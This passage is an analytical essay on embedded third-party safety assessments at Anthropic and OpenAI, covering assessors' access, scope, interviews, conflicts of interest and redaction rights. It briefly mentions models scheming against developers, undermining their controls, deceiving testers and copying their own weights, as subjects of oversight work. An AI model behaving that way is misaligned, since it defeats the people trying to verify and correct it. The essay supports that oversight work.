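| Anthropic, first tier | A narrow investigation; SecureBio is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
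| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | Needs no approval; Anthropic can redact, and the assessor can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices; six people with employee-like access | Similar to the second tier; Anthropic can't veto findings |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them; six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
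| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), with a test of its monitoring to follow | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks with a handful of models and selected records | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
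| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The non-profit Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

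Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but argues that they don't meet Altman's commitment. Both points seem right. But an assessor doesn't always need an employee's access. Someone checking the backup account needs a list of accounts and some logs. They could do without Slack, although searching it for complaints about backups might be the quickest way to find the problem.

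### Scope and records

If the developer and the assessor define the scope as "staff access to weights", an automated backup account that can read the weights falls outside it. The assessor could check every employee's access, find an approval each time, and truthfully report no violations. Readers would take this as confirmation that nobody acting alone can read the weights. A better scope would cover "every person or program that can read the weights, on any system, since 1 May" and give the assessor the right to follow evidence onto unlisted systems.

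The assessor also needs access to more than the finished product. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. It wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, training records, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. Those responses would be just as useful in a security assessment, because an engineer might have reported the backup account a year ago in a ticket that somebody closed without fixing anything.

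OpenAI's agreement with METR gives METR some freedom of this kind. According to OpenAI text quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will set its own priorities and repeat its searches and experiments, but only within one selected training run and on agreed terms of access. A reassuring result would apply only to that run, because the next one could use different rewards and produce a model that behaves differently. In a footnote reported by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledges that the agreement is less expansive than METR's own proposal.

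A developer may also withhold records within the agreed scope. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will find this promise hard to enforce, because it can't check OpenAI's reason for withholding a file without seeing the file.

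During the pilot, Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the backup example, readers who saw "We asked for the list of automated accounts and the developer declined" would know where to direct their next question.

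### Weight theft is outside the announced subjects

The subjects in the table don't include protecting weights from theft. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Weight security isn't in the description of that work either.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest. METR can publish on Anthropic's "practices", which could include who can access the model weights, and it has the kind of internal access it would need to start examining them. But Reuters doesn't list theft among METR's subjects, and METR specialises in evaluating models. If a METR report didn't mention weight security, that wouldn't mean METR had checked it and found it sound.

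Some of the work at OpenAI concerns one kind of insider, the model itself. Apollo is studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and METR will test the monitoring that should catch such attempts. Good results would reduce the worry that an unmonitored model might be able to copy its own weights. They wouldn't help much against a bribed engineer or a foreign intelligence service.

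A buyer who wants evidence about the risk of theft should therefore ask for a separate engagement, such as an audit of access to the weights combined with an attempt to take a dummy file out of the developer's systems. The terms shouldn't let the assessors copy the real weights, because that would add to the number of people who could steal them.

### Choosing whom to interview

Suppose the developer in the backup example has 200 engineers, and the assessor has time for 15 interviews. If the assessor picks the 15 at random, it has about a 55 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the ten engineers who know about the backup account. If the developer picks them, the chance could easily be zero. Even an honest developer could cause this, since it would naturally offer the people who designed the approval rule and can explain it best.

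OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report the backup account would have to do it with the employer's knowledge. Von Arx believes that only two of the four assessors can really talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved.

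Anthropic has taken a more open approach with METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. This should help, though employees might still worry about who is listening. In its proposed principles, published on 14 October, METR asks developers to allow private interviews.

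Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There is a case for this rule, since employees can be mistaken, especially about systems they don't run. Written confirmation also gives readers a statement they can hold the company to, rather than one person's recollection. But the rule makes bad news harder to publish than good news, because OpenAI has much more reason to confirm quickly that a control works than to confirm that it doesn't.

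Assessors can avoid this problem by using each interview to identify records to request. If an engineer mentions the backup account, the assessor can ask for that account's login history and publish what it shows. This works only if the agreement covers that record. Otherwise, the developer can refuse both to provide the record and to confirm what the engineer said, and readers will learn only that the developer declined to confirm something about backups.

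### Protecting employees who speak

Asking the developer for written confirmation can also expose the person who spoke, because the assessor has to reveal what it heard. If only ten engineers know about the backup account, the developer may soon work out who mentioned it. Draft reports create a similar problem because the developer reads them before publication. An assessor should leave job titles and team names out of confirmation requests and drafts, and should look for a second source before asking for confirmation.

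OpenAI has dismissed three safety employees, who later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that Altman's promise was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", and that embedded auditing works only if auditors actually get the same access as employees. OpenAI's public reply addresses the programme, which it calls a first phase.

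Boise State Public Radio doesn't report why OpenAI dismissed the three, so its account isn't evidence that the company punished them for helping investigators. The dismissals could still affect later assessments, because a colleague who saw the company dismiss its contact for outside evaluators may hesitate to take over the role, whatever the reason.

An agreement can make employees less afraid to talk to the assessor by letting any of them do so without telling a manager, and by forbidding the developer to ask who said what. It should also bar the developer from punishing anyone for an honest answer. The assessor can then report how many employees came forward on their own. A report that nobody did is only slightly reassuring, because employees may not have trusted these protections.

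### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much time on site matters. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved in July 2026. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is worth remembering when reading its opinions of the company.)

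If all three people worked on site for all six days, they had a combined 18 working days. At eight hours a day and ten minutes a record, they could have read 864 records if they did nothing else. They had too much material to read it all themselves, and wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". They warned that these agents had much worse judgement and were much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

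These limits affect some findings more than others. Suppose an AI agent recognises four out of every five important records. If 50 records show the same behaviour, it will find about 40, which people can then read themselves. If only one record shows something serious, the agent has a one in five chance of missing it. The investigation is therefore good evidence of any behaviour that the researchers confirmed in the original records, but weaker evidence that nothing else happened.

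More days would have let people read more records, but wouldn't have solved every problem. Greenblatt also admitted that the researchers lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing together, and why. Mother Jones fairly calls the result "not exactly a complete study", though readers know about the weaknesses partly because the investigators disclosed them.

Before starting work of this kind, an assessor can ask for a sample of the records, to estimate how many days the reading will take, and for the right to return after the first analysis. It should also reserve time to check the AI agents' work. If people read 200 randomly chosen records that the agents dismissed and find nothing important, probably no more than about 1.5 per cent of all the dismissed records are important. If the agents dismissed 100,000 records, that could still be as many as 1,500 important records.

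Whether records can leave the building also matters. In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, who used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it means assessors can read the material only on site, so the agreement should allow them more days than if they could take records home.

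### Payment and other ties

A fee that depends on the result is the easiest financial conflict of interest to prevent. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered payment to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on what they found. Even under those terms, an assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid displeasing the client.

OpenAI will cover the computing costs of Transluce's pilot and provide devices and a workspace, but Transluce is taking no payment, which removes one source of pressure. However, Transluce also hopes to do a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, and the two sides haven't finalised the details. An organisation that exists to study AI models may value access as much as money, so the risk of losing access can still put pressure on an unpaid assessor. A developer could reduce that pressure by promising the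 second assessment in writing before the first one starts.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Readers should apply this test to Accenture, which may earn money by helping clients adopt AI systems. If those systems include Claude, a damaging evaluation of Anthropic could hurt Accenture's sales. Before relying on an evaluation by Faculty, a reader should ask how much Accenture earns from work connected with Anthropic and whether Faculty's evaluators share in that income. The evaluation should include the answers, even if they are harmless.

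Goodfire has a different tie to OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is better seen as help for the developer than as a check on it.

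An assessor's past work with a developer can also create a conflict of interest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the pilot builds on earlier joint research with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming. That research gives Apollo useful experience, but it also means Apollo may have to judge whether methods it has already studied with OpenAI work in practice. Apollo's rules bar anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in evaluating it, but they wouldn't cover a researcher whose reputation rests on a joint paper.

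AI companies worry that evaluators who work in their offices could take secrets to a rival, and readers may worry that an evaluator hopes to be hired by the developer. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which make people wait before they change jobs. Readers would need to know whether the waiting period covers moves to the developer, which protects the assessment, or only moves to a rival, which protects the developer.

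Developers usually choose their assessors, even those without any of these ties. Experts told Reuters that this makes independence a concern at both companies. OpenAI must also approve each staff member Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. METR has a desk and laptop, as an inspector would, but it is less independent because a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors.

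### Redactions and the right to publish

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings might reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open.

Companies have a reasonable case for some control over what assessors publish. Anthropic doesn't want to help malicious people or reveal commercially sensitive details of its computing power and training. Assessors need to see such material, and a developer will show them far more of it if they can't publish it freely. Anthropic's approach is to let assessors see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

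Developers also need time to repair flaws. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix what assessors find before publication. An assessor who has spent a few weeks in an unfamiliar system will get some facts wrong, and often only the developer can correct them.

Information that AI companies consider crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks, and this leads to disputes, a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters. Anthropic, for example, does not share its models' architecture with METR. That probably wouldn't affect a check on who can read the weights, but it could matter to an assessor who wants to know whether a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is really doing, because the answer may depend partly on how the model works inside.

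#### From approval to redaction

The agreements have improved since 2025. Excerpts from OpenAI's earlier contracts show that assessors needed written approval before publishing anything. One excerpt also treated the agreement's terms as confidential, so an assessor bound by it couldn't freely tell readers about the limits on its work. If such an assessor published nothing, readers couldn't tell whether it had found nothing or failed to get approval.

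METR now has much stronger rights at Anthropic. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can describe a redaction and publicly question it without revealing the hidden text, which gives Anthropic a reason to avoid unjustified redactions.

Apollo has similar rights at OpenAI, but weaker ones over evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. In the backup example, Apollo's terms would allow a sentence such as "We concluded that some accounts can read the weights without approval, but the developer removed our evidence." Readers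 would have to take the assessor's word for it, but that is still far better than a report that omits the problem.

METR and Redwood's exercise at OpenAI in the summer had weaker terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two non-profits couldn't independently disclose the redactions. The non-profits expect more transparency next time.

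Even so, the summary showed that the researchers had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Outside evidence therefore supports the existence of the flaws, but the repairs are only "stated". The researchers assessed the system as it stood up to 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. A right to return and retest it would have helped readers more than a longer summary.

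#### Results that only the developer can see

Transluce controls the text of its report and will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results on such models. If the released models behave well and the internal one deceives its testers, the public report could be accurate and still omit the most worrying result.

To limit this problem, Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as independent. The committee could act on a bad result that the public never sees. But it is still part of OpenAI, so outsiders have to trust it to respond. Sending the same report to a regulator would let an outside body respond as well.

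A developer can also control a report through delay. If the agreement lets the developer fix a flaw before publication, the developer could delay the report for as long as it left the flaw unfixed. The agreement should therefore set a deadline, such as 90 days, after which the assessor can publish the finding without the details an attacker would need. METR's principles include timely publication, which a contract should define with a specific date.

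### Terms that make a report reliable

Readers should look for an assessment's terms before reading its conclusions. Transluce has promised to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and other assessors could do the same. The first column below lists the most important terms.

| Term | How to read a report without it |
|---|---|
| The scope names the claim, systems and dates, and the assessor can follow evidence beyond them | Apply the conclusion only to the systems the assessor examined |
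| The assessor chooses the records and lists every request the developer refused | Read "we found no problems" as "we found none in what the developer showed us" |
| The assessor chooses whom to interview and speaks to them privately, and the developer can't punish them or ask who spoke | Give little weight to the absence of complaints from staff |
| People have time to read the key records and check a random sample of any work done by AI | Trust what the report found more than what it ruled out |
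| The report discloses payment, other business, past joint work and job restrictions | Look for a second assessor without such ties before relying on praise |
| The developer can redact only for listed reasons, and the assessor can explain the effect | Assume that a missing passage could limit the conclusion |
| The agreement sets a publication date, and the assessor doesn't need approval | Don't treat the absence of a report as good news |
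| The assessor can retest repairs | Treat "fixed" as the developer's own claim |

An assessor rarely gets all eight terms, but a report can still be useful when one is missing. A missing term usually weakens favorable findings more than critical ones, because a developer with too much control would be more likely to remove criticism than praise. METR and Redwood's finding of new vulnerabilities is believable even though OpenAI could redact their summary. A finding of no new vulnerabilities, published under the same terms, would have been much less convincing.

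The table also helps a reader decide what to ask next. Suppose the assessor in the backup example reports that it found no unapproved access to the weights. The assessment covered only "staff access", the developer chose the 15 engineers, and the assessor had six days. The reader should ask the developer how many automated accounts can read the weights, and who last checked that count against the storage system's records. If nobody has checked, the report can't support a claim that nobody acting alone reads the weights.
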